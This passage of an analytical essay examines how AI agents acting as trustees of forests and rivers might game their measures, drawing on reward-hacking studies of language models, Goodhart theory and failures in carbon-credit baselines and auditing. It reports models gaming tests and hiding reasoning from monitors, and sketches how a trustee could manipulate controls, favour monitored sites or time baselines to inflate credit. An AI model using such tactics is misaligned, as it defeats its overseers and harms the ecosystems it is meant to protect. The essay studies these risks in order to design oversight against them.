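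Penalising the gaming that a monitor catches also gives a model a reason to game in ways the monitor misses, as METR warned in 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. It hasn't found the cause, and believes that it did not train on the reasoning directly to any significant degree. This weakens one of the better hopes for overseeing AI trustees, which is to read their logs. Even among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in only 72% of gaming episodes, usually presented as ordinary efficiency.

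### Whether more capable models game more

Rogero collects comparisons that disagree on whether more capable models game tests more. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with a different exception: newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The SpecBench researchers found less gaming among more capable models.

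OpenAI's last two model generations differed in how much they cheated on tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. The cheating prevented METR from measuring Sol's ability. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Sol's successor, Astra, is more capable but cheated far less in OpenAI's tests.

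The most likely explanation is that a model's inclination to game a test is separate from its ability to do so. Training can raise or lower the inclination, while ability determines which shortcuts the model can find if it tries. The one steady trend Rogero reports is that more capable models game tests in more sophisticated ways. A trustee built on a stronger model might attempt fewer shortcuts than one built on a weaker model, but its overseers would have more trouble noticing the ones it did attempt.

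A model's inclination to game tests is also hard to measure with one kind of task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used 21 text games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combination of winning and rarely gaming the test. But how often a model gamed the test in one kind of game did not predict how often it did so in another. A low rate of gaming on programming tests would therefore be weak grounds for trusting a model with a forest.

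### Why the true result rises and then falls

A trustee can also fail without breaking any rule. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how ordinary optimization of a proxy first helps and then harms the true goal. The paper represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point. The point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward gives each coordinate a weight, so the total reward increases fastest in one direction. The proxy and the true goal correspond to two such directions, with an angle between them.

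A hypothetical river trustee can spend its $12 million in two ways. Restoring a kilometre of wetland costs $2 million, and planting trees along a kilometre of bank costs $1 million. The trustee's score counts kilometres of either kind, but only wetland benefits the fish.

score = wetland km + planted km

true benefit = wetland km

2 × wetland km + planted km ≤ 12

An optimizer that always moves in the direction of fastest increase will expand both kinds of work equally, since each kilometre adds one point. The money runs out at 4 km of each, with a score of 8 and a true benefit of 4. Up to this point, raising the score has also helped the fish. But the optimizer can still raise its score by replacing each kilometre of wetland with two kilometres of planted bank, which adds one point and removes one unit of benefit. It ends with 12 km of trees and no wetland, for a score of 12 and a benefit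 of zero.

The budget limit caused the harm. The proxy and the goal are 45 degrees apart, and at any angle below 90 degrees, pursuing the proxy also advances the goal at first. When the optimizer reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and move along that edge, and its new direction may lead away from the goal. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the score gained per unit of movement shrinks with each turn, and they use this to explain why heavier optimization makes a fall in the true reward more likely. In their simulations, which used small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

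### Stopping early and planning for the worst

If designers know roughly how far the proxy could be from the goal, they can work out when to stop. Call the largest plausible angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the optimizer should stop once

score gained per unit of movement < sin(θ) × the proxy's steepest possible gain

Past that point, the trustee would start to do worse on at least one goal that the designers cannot rule out. In the river example, the steepest gain is 1.41 per unit, and it drops to 0.45 when the money runs out. If the designers allow for their score being off by up to 45 degrees, the threshold is 1, and the trustee stops with 4 km of wetland left. If they think it is off by at most 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.37, and the trustee continues until the wetland is gone.

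This stopping rule prevented the fall in every simulation, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the example, a trustee that knew what fish need would have spent everything on wetland and restored 6 km instead of 4.

Another method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable goal within the angle. At 45 degrees, the river might need only wetland or only trees, so the best guarantee comes from making the smaller of the two figures as large as possible, which again means 4 km of each. The advantage over early stopping is that this method considers every policy, not just those along one path.

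Both methods depend on θ, and if designers set it too low, the result can be as bad as having no safeguard. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by checking the proxy against an expensive but trustworthy judgement, which for a river might mean comparing the score with full ecological surveys. But those surveys would cover the kinds of management that people have already tried. If a capable optimizer finds a new action that earns points and does nothing for the river, the true θ is larger than the estimate.

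Language models can follow the same curve. Karwowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2023) optimized a language model against a learned reward. The model's performance by a more trusted standard rose and then fell, though less sharply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses a separate economic theory of information to give a related warning that training a language model towards one fixed, learned reward can amplify that reward's errors. Thaman's results also show the role of effort, which the geometry leaves out. Agents took shortcuts more often when the honest route got longer, even though the shortcuts and the goal had not changed.

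### Outside programming

These findings may not apply to trustees of nature, because most of the agents were writing code. A coding agent often has access to the test that scores it and gets a result in minutes, whereas a trustee's satellite images come from equipment it doesn't run, and trees take years to grow. Many of the tasks were also deliberately extreme, so they may not represent ordinary programming either.

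There is less evidence from other fields. Rogero cites a medical case in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places. This failure involved no attempt to cheat. A model that estimates wildlife from photographs could go wrong the same way, by learning which sites usually have animals. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found that language-model agents in a sustainability game, even without permission to lie, misstated their planned attacks to rivals. This is less helpful here because it is deception between competitors, not gaming of a measure.

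A more serious objection is that developers could train a model to care about the purpose behind a goal. The best support is from Apollo's tests of Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This task resembles a trustee's job because it involves keeping honest records for a party that can't complain. Astra's behavior also differs markedly from that of o3, which kept gaming its task after METR had mentioned Alzheimer's patients.

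Someone would have to judge an AI trustee's work, and if the judge is another AI model, its verdict becomes a proxy for the real goal. In *HARVE* (2026), eight openly available scoring models rated a good answer above a gamed one in only 68% to 84% of pairs on average. These models were small by current standards. Stronger judges may do better, although size alone did not solve the problem among these eight.

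The experiments also cover only part of what a trustee might do. They mostly count acts that an overseer would call cheating if he saw them, such as defeating a test or ignoring a restriction, and developers can penalise those acts. They offer much less evidence about selective enrolment and neglect, which even an honest model could commit if its objective rewarded them.

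## Independent monitoring: forest carbon projects

Forest carbon projects have long had outside auditors, yet many issued far too many credits. The best-studied projects belong to REDD+, the tropical forest framework, and sell their credits through Verra, a Washington nonprofit that runs the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits. An auditor from another company checked each project's figures, but the developer, which ran the project and sold the credits, hired that auditor. The developer had also chosen the comparison forest, forecast the losses and measured the results before the audit.

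### How developers set their own baselines

The developer of a first-generation REDD+ project picked a reference area, a stretch of forest outside the project that was supposed to face similar threats. The developer measured past deforestation there and used a model to forecast the baseline, the amount of forest the project area would lose without protection.

Verra approved four methodologies for these projects. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to stay within 10% of the range found in the project area, and a third allowed 20%. The fourth, VM0009, set no similarity requirement. Depending on the methodology, the developer could forecast deforestation with a historical average, a straight line, a curve or a simulation.

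*Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., cites research in which the same forest project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one methodology as under another. South Pole, the developer of the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, first expected about 52 million credits. After it applied the VM0009 methodology, the estimate rose to nearly 200 million, and Verra's rules let the baseline behind that estimate stand for ten years. Verra has since asked for compensation for 15 million excess credits, but the credits that buyers had already used remain valid.

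Many of the forecasting models could not reproduce past deforestation. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of nine projects in which the best model scored 11.7% for matching the historical record, and three scored under 1%. In contrast, the Suruí project in Brazil combined a properly tested model with the knowledge of the indigenous people who live there. Of 12 baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only Suruí's followed the trend that researchers later estimated from similar land. The project still failed, because illegal miners and ranchers moved in.

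### Auditors on the developer's payroll

The developer chose and paid the auditor, and Verra earned a fee for every credit it issued. Ostfeld puts those fees at $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of Verra's revenue. An auditor could favour a client without lying. Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. If each judgment leans slightly in the client's favour, the combined error can be large.

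Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research or reporting had found to overstate their benefits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the auditors still active at the end of 2024 had approved at least one of these projects. The news outlet Drilled gives the numbers as 21 of 33 auditors, and 305 audits in all.

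Verra rejects the conclusion in *Beyond the Headlines*, objecting that Coglianese and Giles picked projects they already knew to be bad, out of 2,485 on its registry. This objection is fair, since any auditor with enough clients will eventually pass a bad project. Verra also says that four auditing firms were responsible for most of the faulty approvals. It argues that the party seeking certification pays in almost every regulated industry, and asks who else would. Verra's staff review every audit, but they had reviewed those 305 audits too. Since 2024, Verra has also scored auditors' performance and can suspend the weak ones.

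An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers an answer to Verra's question about who else would pay. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 industrial plants. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, often for less than the measurements would have cost. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did.

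For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. A separate agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. The same auditors kept skewing their reports for plants under the old arrangement during the same months, so the arrangement caused the false reporting, not a few dishonest auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package and can't say which had the largest effect.

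Verra argues that a flat fee wouldn't suit carbon projects because each one is complex in its own way. A central fund could still pay a negotiated fee, so this is a weak reason for letting developers choose their auditors. A more serious limit on the Gujarat result is that it concerns chimney smoke, which can be measured directly. An inspector can repeat an auditor's smoke reading, but can't measure how much forest would have disappeared without a carbon project.

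### Six evaluations of 44 projects

Researchers can later estimate how much forest would have been lost without a project by using matched controls, which are pieces of unprotected land that closely resembled the project area when the project began. In one method, a program samples 30-metre satellite pixels inside the project and matches each to the most similar pixel outside it. Both pixels must be in the same country and type of ecosystem and have the same forest history, with similar altitude, slope, travel time to a town and surrounding tree cover. The program excludes land within 5 km of any REDD+ project, in case loggers have moved there. The researchers then compare how much forest each set of pixels later lost, and repeat the matching 100 times.

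Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of this general kind, covering 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Thirty-six projects lost less forest than their controls. The difference was statistically significant in only 12, so the evidence that REDD+ helped is stronger for the projects as a group than for most of them individually. Eight projects lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly.

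In aggregate, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects account for much of the excess. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4.0. The average ratio across individual projects that did slow deforestation was 4.1. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, avoided more deforestation than they claimed.

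If developers had simply been bad at forecasting deforestation, more of their forecasts should have been too low. One-sided error can arise without cheating, because conservation projects tend to be on remote land that few people want to clear, and forecasts that overlook this will nearly all be too high. But for most projects, Verra's rules also allowed a different methodology or different settings that would have given a more credible forecast. In four projects, forecasts under the VM0006 methodology did not differ significantly from the evaluations.

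### Testing the industry's objections

Defenders of the projects had objected mainly that the earlier evaluations used different methods and disagreed with one another, and that global forest maps detect less deforestation than the custom maps developers commission. If a global map misses clearing in the control areas, the land outside the project will look safer than it was, and the project will seem to have achieved less than it did.

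Swinfield and colleagues answered the first objection by averaging the evaluations of each project and using the spread between them to measure the uncertainty. Even so, 32 projects had claimed significantly more than they achieved. The six evaluations agree that the excess was large, but they are not fully independent, because several use the same satellite data and some of their authors also worked on the synthesis.

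To test the objection about maps, the researchers compared the global map with the developers' own maps inside 36 project areas. The global map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, and the developers' maps showed 0.17%. When the researchers used a broader definition of forest and counted only lasting clearance, the global figure fell to a level not significantly different from the developers'. Neither comparison supports the objection. The researchers couldn't compare the maps in the reference areas because the projects' documents did not report deforestation there.

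Developers had published the reference areas only as pictures in project documents, so the team had to trace them by hand or extract them by colour, which it managed for 17 projects. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, and both make clearing more likely. For one project in Peru, the reference area lay just outside the boundary, but the average journey to a town with a clinic took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project.

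Forest in the 17 reference areas disappeared at a median of 0.69% a year, compared with 0.41% in the matched controls. A hypothetical project of 100,000 hectares that loses 0.30% a year shows what that gap is worth:

credited hectares = (baseline rate − observed rate) × area

with the reference area: (0.69% − 0.30%) × 100,000 = 390

with matched controls: (0.41% − 0.30%) × 100,000 = 110

The baseline is 1.7 times as high, but the credits are 3.5 times as high because they depend on the difference between the baseline and the project's actual rate of loss. A less effective project that loses 0.40% a year would get credit for 290 hectares instead of 10, which is 29 times as much. The error therefore accounts for a larger share of a project's income when the project achieves less.

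With only 17 projects, the gap between 0.69% and 0.41% could be due to chance (p = 0.11). There is stronger evidence that the reference areas were more accessible and less forested.

Swinfield and colleagues then replaced the parts of the calculation one at a time to see how much each contributed to the excess. In these 17 projects, the developers had claimed a median saving of 0.95% of the forest a year, while matched controls supported 0.18%. The choice of map for the project area explained 2% of the difference and the choice of reference area 57%. Differences between maps of the reference areas reduced the excess by 37%, and the researchers attribute the remaining 78% to forecasting. The 78% is uncertain because they had to guess what the developers' maps would have shown in the reference areas. Without that guess, forecasting would account for about 40%, but in both cases the excess came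 from choices that developers controlled.

The matched controls have weaknesses too. The researchers had to use travel time to a healthcare facility as a proxy for land value. However, according to a calculation in one of the six evaluations, an unmeasured difference between projects and controls could explain away the excess only if its effect were several times that of the strongest measured difference. West and colleagues, who favour this kind of analysis, caution that no single method should be considered definitive.

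### Baselines from a third party

Verra's main response was a new methodology, VM0048, released in November 2023. A contractor now estimates how much forest a whole country or state is likely to lose, based on the previous ten years or so. Contractors also map the risk of loss across the territory, and Verra gives each project a share of the expected loss in proportion to the risk on its land. Since the total is fixed, one project's share can't grow without shrinking somebody else's. Verra names Clark University and the research group CTrees as the providers for two Brazilian states. Other specialists review the data, and Verra publishes a free, lower-resolution version of each map and gives anyone three weeks to report errors.

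The change seems substantial. Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits for buyers, estimates in *VM0048 after two years* (2026) that 15 established projects in Brazil would receive about 40% fewer credits on average, and some at least 90% fewer. It reported in April 2026 that Verra had not yet issued any credits under the new rules, and that some developers had hurried to request verification before the new maps became compulsory. None of the four projects then seeking verification in Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia was likely to use the new maps. Developers still monitor deforestation on their own sites and choose the figure for how much carbon each hectare holds.

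Swinfield and colleagues consider independent baselines critical but insufficient. A contractor with no stake in the credits can still forecast deforestation incorrectly. In territories without a scheme, actual deforestation has differed from forecasts by as much as 100%, because governments, crop prices and the weather change. Madhavapeddy (2026), one of Swinfield's co-authors, reports in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* that fire accounted for 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier. He points out that nobody fitting a baseline to 2002–2012 could have anticipated this.

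A fair forecast also allows adverse selection. Suppose the map predicts that ten similar forests of 100,000 hectares will lose 0.5% a year each, and is right on average. Five of them would lose 0.9%, and the other five, whose owners have secure title and good fences, would lose 0.1%. The owners can look up the map before they decide whether to enrol. If only the safe five join, each is credited with saving 400 hectares a year without doing anything, even though nobody has tampered with the baseline. Calyx notes that the maps do overlook such differences between owners. A government that can choose when to enrol its whole territory could similarly wait until it expects losses below the forecast.

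Swinfield and colleagues therefore want registries to issue credits only after comparing each project with matched controls over the same years. A drought or a fall in the price of beef would then affect both the project and its controls. They argue that this need not delay payment, since projects already wait for their own forest to be measured. Verra uses a version of this method for managed forests in the United States, where one project in the Appalachians received 18,326 credits. The method would correct the forecast but only partly fix the adverse selection, because satellite images don't show land titles.

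Fewer credits would mean less money for each project unless prices rose. Forest credits now sell for around $5 to $15 a tonne. Madhavapeddy thinks the pressure to inflate the number of credits would disappear if they sold for anything like the price of removing carbon by machine. A higher price would help honest projects survive on fewer credits, but it would also raise the reward for each false credit, so outside checks would matter more.

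### Keeping an AI trustee away from its own score

These findings suggest that an AI trustee should not choose its baseline, own the sensors that determine its score, or select its auditor. Of these three roles, VM0048 has so far taken only the choice of baseline away from developers.

| Job | First REDD+ projects | Projects under VM0048 | AI trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the baseline | Developer | Verra and its contractors | An outside body, after the period ends |
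| Measuring the site | Developer | Developer | An agency that owns the sensors |
| Choosing and paying the auditor | Developer | Developer | A public body, by lot, from a central fund |

The trustee objective for a forest could define the score as the loss in matched forests minus the loss in the trustee's own, with the outside body supplying both figures. The trustee could use any number of cameras to plan its work, but nothing they recorded would count towards the score. The objective should also forbid the trustee to contact the auditor except through a channel that other people can read. The company that built the trustee needs the same restrictions. If the auditor is an AI, it has no fee of its own to protect, but the firm that sells it does. That firm has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat if the trustee's operator can switch suppliers.

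Separating these jobs would remove the easiest methods of gaming, such as forecasting a disaster or moving a camera. A capable optimizer could still influence a baseline that it doesn't set. Suppose it shifts 50 hectares of clearing from its own forest to its control forest. Its own loss falls by 50 hectares and the control's rises by 50, so its score improves by 100 hectares while the region loses as much forest as before. Human developers would struggle to direct displaced loggers so precisely, and the researchers' 5 km exclusion zone excludes the nearest cases. But a trustee that knew the matching rules could predict which distant forests the program was likely to pick as controls. If copies of the trustee managed most of the forests in a region, there might be no untouched land left for comparison.

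### What the monitor can't see

A trustee can also score well without tampering with any instruments, by learning what they detect and protecting only that. Satellites detect missing trees much better than missing animals. A trustee with twenty rangers could send all of them to stop logging and none to stop hunting, and its forest would keep an excellent score while losing its animals. If the monitoring agency has cameras at only some sites, the trustee could have its rangers patrol those and neglect the rest.

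Random site visits are the best remedy for neglect of particular places. Suppose a trustee manages 200 sites and lets 20 of them decline. An inspector who visits 10 sites at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and with 20 visits the chance rises to 89%. The visits can also show whether the trustee favours sites with cameras. If those sites do better every year than the ones chosen at random, it probably does. The random selection has to include places that are hard to reach, and the trustee must not learn of it in advance, which could be difficult to arrange if the trustee also handles the rangers' rosters and the boat bookings. The inspector also needs to look at more than trees, or the visits will miss the same problems that the satellite does.

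Undisclosed measures can cover what a known list leaves out. The overseers might survey frogs one year and fallen timber the next, and announce the choice only afterwards. Experiments with coding agents lend this some support, since gaming was far more common when a model could read its whole scoring function. However, secrecy weakens over time, because the trustee can learn something about the measures from every published score, and copies in other forests could pool what they learn. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that let outsiders expose problems with REDD+ projects. Swinfield's team could check the projects only to the extent that their boundaries and claims were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish a long list of possible measures in advance, draw a few at random at the end of the year, and then release all the data.

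The trustee may also supply the evidence its auditor relies on. West and colleagues describe auditors of REDD+ projects' social safeguards who had little time on site and depended on what the project's staff told them. A review of 18 projects found that these auditors often missed breaches and often accepted the developer's excuse for those they found. An AI trustee would hold the most complete records of its forest and could write a plausible justification for each of the hundred judgments in an audit. The auditor should therefore work from the raw sensor data and record its own estimate before opening the trustee's report.

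If the auditor is an AI system, it should not share the trustee's underlying model. Two copies of one model tend to misread the same images in the same way and accept the same excuses. If each auditor missed one false claim in five, two with unrelated errors would both miss only one in 25, while two copies might both miss one in five. Models from different companies would fall somewhere in between, because they learn from many of the same scientific papers and might check the same satellite images. A ranger who walks the forest probably shares fewer of their errors.

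Overseers can measure how good an auditor is. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. This is awkward in a factory but easy with an AI auditor. An agency could insert images of cleared forest into one data feed in fifty and count how many the auditor flags. The agency would learn little about kinds of deception it hadn't thought to imitate, and an auditor that could recognise the planted images might be careful only with those.

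## Paying for results: Australian regrowth and jurisdictional forest credits

Even a perfect auditor can check only whether a project has met its conditions for payment. Those conditions can be actions, such as taking sheep off a paddock, or results, such as a measured gain in forest. Australia's most popular forest carbon method officially rewards results, but it calculates them with a model, so in practice it has paid landholders mostly for changing how they graze their land. Elsewhere, national and regional governments sell credits for measured falls in deforestation across their whole territory. Both approaches have paid for gains that the payment may not have caused.

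### Credits from a growth model

Landholders using Australia's human-induced regeneration method let native forest grow back from seeds and roots already in the ground, mostly by reducing grazing by livestock and feral animals. By May 2024, 467 projects covered 42 million hectares, more than 5% of Australia, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Human-induced regeneration method* (2025). The regulator, a government agency, had issued these projects 43.2 million credits. The method closed to new projects in October 2023, but existing ones can keep earning credits until about 2050.

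Measuring trees over such an area would be expensive, so landholders estimate the carbon with a government model called FullCAM. It assumes that the land starts with little woody vegetation and grows towards the most that the site could support. Under average climate conditions, a recent version of the formula is

above-ground biomass after a years = site maximum × e^(−23.81/a)

This gives 9% of the maximum after ten years, 20% after 15 and 39% after 25. The formula doesn't use any measurements of the trees on the site, so a landholder would receive credit for the same growth even if half the trees were there before the project began.

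Several rules were supposed to exclude such land. The land must have had no forest for ten years, grazing, clearing or something similar must have held back regrowth, and the new trees must have started growing at about the same time. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues read these rules as limiting the method to cleared land in *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects*. The Clean Energy Regulator and the environment department replied in 2023 that no rule required earlier clearing, and that the method's designers had wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to clear land.

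The critics' reading seems better because the original method, according to its official guide, applies to land cleared of native vegetation. The regulator's concern about incentives is reasonable, but accepting only land cleared before the scheme began would have addressed it.

### What happened to the trees

Macintosh, of the Australian National University, and his colleagues divided the credited land of 116 early projects into 35,362 cells of 100 hectares. Only 5% of the cells were on land that had mostly been cleared. In 29% of the cells, the tree canopy had been dense enough to count as forest at some time between 2001 and the project's registration.

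The regulator checks projects for regrowth between their sixth and tenth years. A cell can pass by having at least 7.5% canopy cover or by gaining at least 5 percentage points. Macintosh and colleagues found that 45% of cells had done neither by 2023. They did not test a third way to pass that the regulator allows, so the official failure rate could be lower. But land that always had trees can meet the 7.5% threshold without any regrowth. In New South Wales, 99% of cells failed the researchers' test for cleared land, but 61% met the 7.5% threshold.

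Canopy cover in the credited areas rose in wet years and fell in dry ones, as it had since 1990. To separate the projects' effect from the weather, the researchers matched each cell with a similar one within 3 km of the project boundary. Between 2012 and 2023, the project cells gained slightly more canopy than their matches, and the difference was statistically significant. Individually, 49 projects did better than the land outside, 36 did worse and 31 were no different. Controlling grazing may therefore have increased canopy slightly, but landholders received credits for growing forests.

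An earlier study by Macintosh's group used a different satellite dataset and 182 projects, which had received 27.4 million credits by mid-2022. Woody vegetation had spread over an extra 0.8% of their credited land. The 143 projects where it had shrunk or barely changed had received 22.9 million of the credits.

Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues dispute the measurements in *National-scale datasets underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian human-induced native forest regeneration*. Three of the four are affiliated with RegenCo or Climate Friendly, companies that develop carbon projects, but their objection is plausible because satellites are poor at detecting young regrowth. It is less convincing where the credits imply that the trees are no longer young. Regrowth in these landscapes should have enough canopy to count as forest by the time it stores between 13.2 and 20.2 tonnes of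 carbon dioxide per hectare. In the earlier study, 75 projects had credits for at least 13.2 tonnes per hectare, but only 21% of their credited land was forest.

### The regulator's defence

The Clean Energy Regulator argues that it issues credits gradually and that landholders must remove from their projects any area that fails to regenerate. They had removed about 5% of the credited land by May 2024. The regulator expects more removals, which reduce its lower forecast of total credits for projects already reporting from 170 million to 123 million. Most of the credits have yet to be issued, so later checks could correct part of the error.

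According to The Queenslander's *'Forests on the moon'* (2026), a regulator's spokesman told a Senate inquiry in October 2026 that if the trees don't grow, "the credits are not issued". This may be roughly true over 25 years, but not in the first decade, when a landholder can collect credits for years before the first regrowth check. A rule added in 2018 requires 90% of the credited area to become forest within 15 years. For older projects, the 15 years run from registration, even if the model assumes growth started well before then. Some therefore have more than 20 years of modelled growth before they must show a forest.

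The regulator also cites a 2021 study that found strong evidence of extra vegetation, and several official reviews that found the method sound. One reviewer, Cris Brack, concluded that the projects were regenerating. Critics at ANU (2024) replied that his report contained no data on how canopy cover had changed over time, the main point in dispute. In September 2026, the Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Australian Carbon Credit Unit Scheme* again called the wider scheme fundamentally sound. Macintosh told the Senate inquiry that some of the land could never support a forest. The satellite evidence supports his doubts about whether the credited forests exist, but it doesn't show that the projects achieved nothing.

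The critics argue that rain limits tree growth in these dry rangelands far more than grazing does. If they are right, the approved action was also the wrong one, because a landholder could have removed every sheep and passed every audit of his grazing records, yet seen almost no tree growth.

### Paying a whole territory

Jurisdictional REDD+ pays a government for a measured fall in deforestation across a state or country. Mongabay's *Setting the record straight on jurisdictional REDD+* (2025) describes Brazil's version, in which officials measure the change across the whole territory rather than on individual properties. This prevents anyone from picking a convenient reference area. If loggers move from one valley to the next, the total stays the same, so leakage within the territory earns no credits. Buyers have committed more than $3 billion for credits under one standard, ART TREES.

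The baseline is typically a simple average of recent years, which is predictably wrong when clearing has been rising or falling. Suppose annual clearing in one state has fallen steadily from 1,400 hectares to 1,000 over five years. The average is 1,200, so if clearing stays at 1,000, the state earns 200 hectares of credit a year without doing anything new. A neighbouring state where clearing has risen steadily from 1,000 to 1,400 has the same baseline, but must cut clearing by 200 hectares before it earns anything. The first state therefore has much more reason to join, although the second needs the help more.

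An April 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested whether governments take advantage of this. It used satellite data for every eligible jurisdiction and found that two simple metrics could predict over 30% of the errors in the baselines. Governments that used those metrics to decide whether to enrol could generate millions of credits for gains that would have happened anyway, but the study found no systematic evidence that any had done so.

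That is reassuring about the governments that have enrolled so far, but much less so about an AI trustee, because the opportunity exists and two metrics are enough to find it. Officials may not have looked, or may have had political reasons to enrol that outweighed the money. A capable optimizer that could choose when its territory joined would probably check those two metrics early on.

### Clearing just before the baseline closes

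The researchers did find that deforestation rose significantly for a short time just before crediting began in about half of the enrolled jurisdictions. They suggest that private landowners expected new restrictions and cleared their land while they still could. This clearing raised the baseline, even if the landowners did not care about it.

Suppose a state normally loses 1,000 hectares of forest a year. Its baseline is the average annual loss over the previous five years and applies for the next five. In the last year before crediting, landowners clear an extra 500 hectares.

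baseline = (4 × 1,000 + 1,500) ÷ 5 = 1,100 hectares a year

credit = 5 × (1,100 − 1,000) = 500 hectares

The state has lost 500 hectares of forest and can now sell credits for saving 500. At 400 tonnes per hectare and $10 a tonne, the credits are worth $2 million. The result is worse if the landowners would have cleared those 500 hectares later anyway, because clearing them early also reduces clearing during the crediting period.

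| Hectares | Cleared in the five years before | Baseline per year | Cleared in the five years of crediting | Credited | Total cleared in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady clearing | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 500 extra beforehand | 5,500 | 1,100 | 5,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 500 brought forward | 5,500 | 1,100 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the forest ends up just as it would have been anyway, but the state has 1,000 hectares of credit. A trustee could produce this outcome without clearing any forest. It could postpone hiring rangers until the baseline period ended and cite a sensible reason, such as the rainy season.

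The same arithmetic works against conservation when the baseline is next updated. A hectare saved in one period earns a hectare of credit but lowers the next baseline by a fifth of a hectare a year for five years, which cancels the credit. Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026), in *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*, call this a ratchet effect and warn that countries may deliberately underperform today to avoid tougher targets later. An AI trustee that valued all periods equally would gain nothing by reducing clearing temporarily.

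### A real fall with an uncertain cause

Even an accurate measurement of deforestation doesn't show who reduced it. East Kalimantan, an Indonesian province on Borneo, was among the first regions below national level to receive payments of this kind. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) compares it with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other places chosen to match the province's earlier trend. Deforestation fell in East Kalimantan, but the paper found no statistically significant effect of the programme from 2019 to 2024 or in the two years before the province could earn payments. Deforestation was also falling across Indonesia, plausibly because of national reforms that began after 2015.

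A second method, which used no outside comparison, was more favourable, associating the programme with significant reductions in the early years that did not last. The two results are compatible if the province and the national government were pursuing the same policies, because places outside the province would then have improved too. A moderate effect is also hard to detect in a single province. The buyers paid as if the programme had helped, but the evidence does not settle whether it did.

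The equivalent problem for an AI trustee is luck. A trustee that took over a forest just before a national crackdown on logging would look excellent, and its operator might copy its methods elsewhere. One that took over before a drought might be shut down despite doing good work.

### Keeping the baseline unknown

If predictable baselines invite gaming, administrators could keep them unknown until the crediting period ends. They could do this in two ways, with quite different effects.

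One option is to keep the choice of baseline years secret, but against an agent that maximises its average score, this protects no better than a public average over more years. Suppose officials announce that they will draw five years at random from the last 15 and average those. The extra 500 hectares cleared in the final year now have a one-in-three chance of counting, so the expected reward falls from 500 hectares of credit to 167. A public 15-year average would give the same result. Secrecy may still deter a cautious official, because people often dislike a gamble, but a capable optimizer would work out the average of the baselines it thought possible and act on that.

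The other way is to publish the rule but make the baseline depend on future events, as Swinfield's team proposed for individual forest projects. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues also want evaluators to estimate the baseline afterwards, using matched controls or a synthetic control. A government then couldn't know in advance the baseline it had to beat, but outsiders could still check the calculation, which they couldn't do if the rule were secret.

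This version is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of early clearing. Evaluators choose controls with a similar history, so a burst of clearing before the start would lead them to choose places with more deforestation, and the baseline would rise again. To avoid this, they would need to match on years before anyone knew the scheme was coming. Sellers would also find it harder to borrow against credits they might never receive. A fixed payment for running costs could cover some of that risk, but the scheme would again be paying partly for effort.

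### Outcomes and catastrophe

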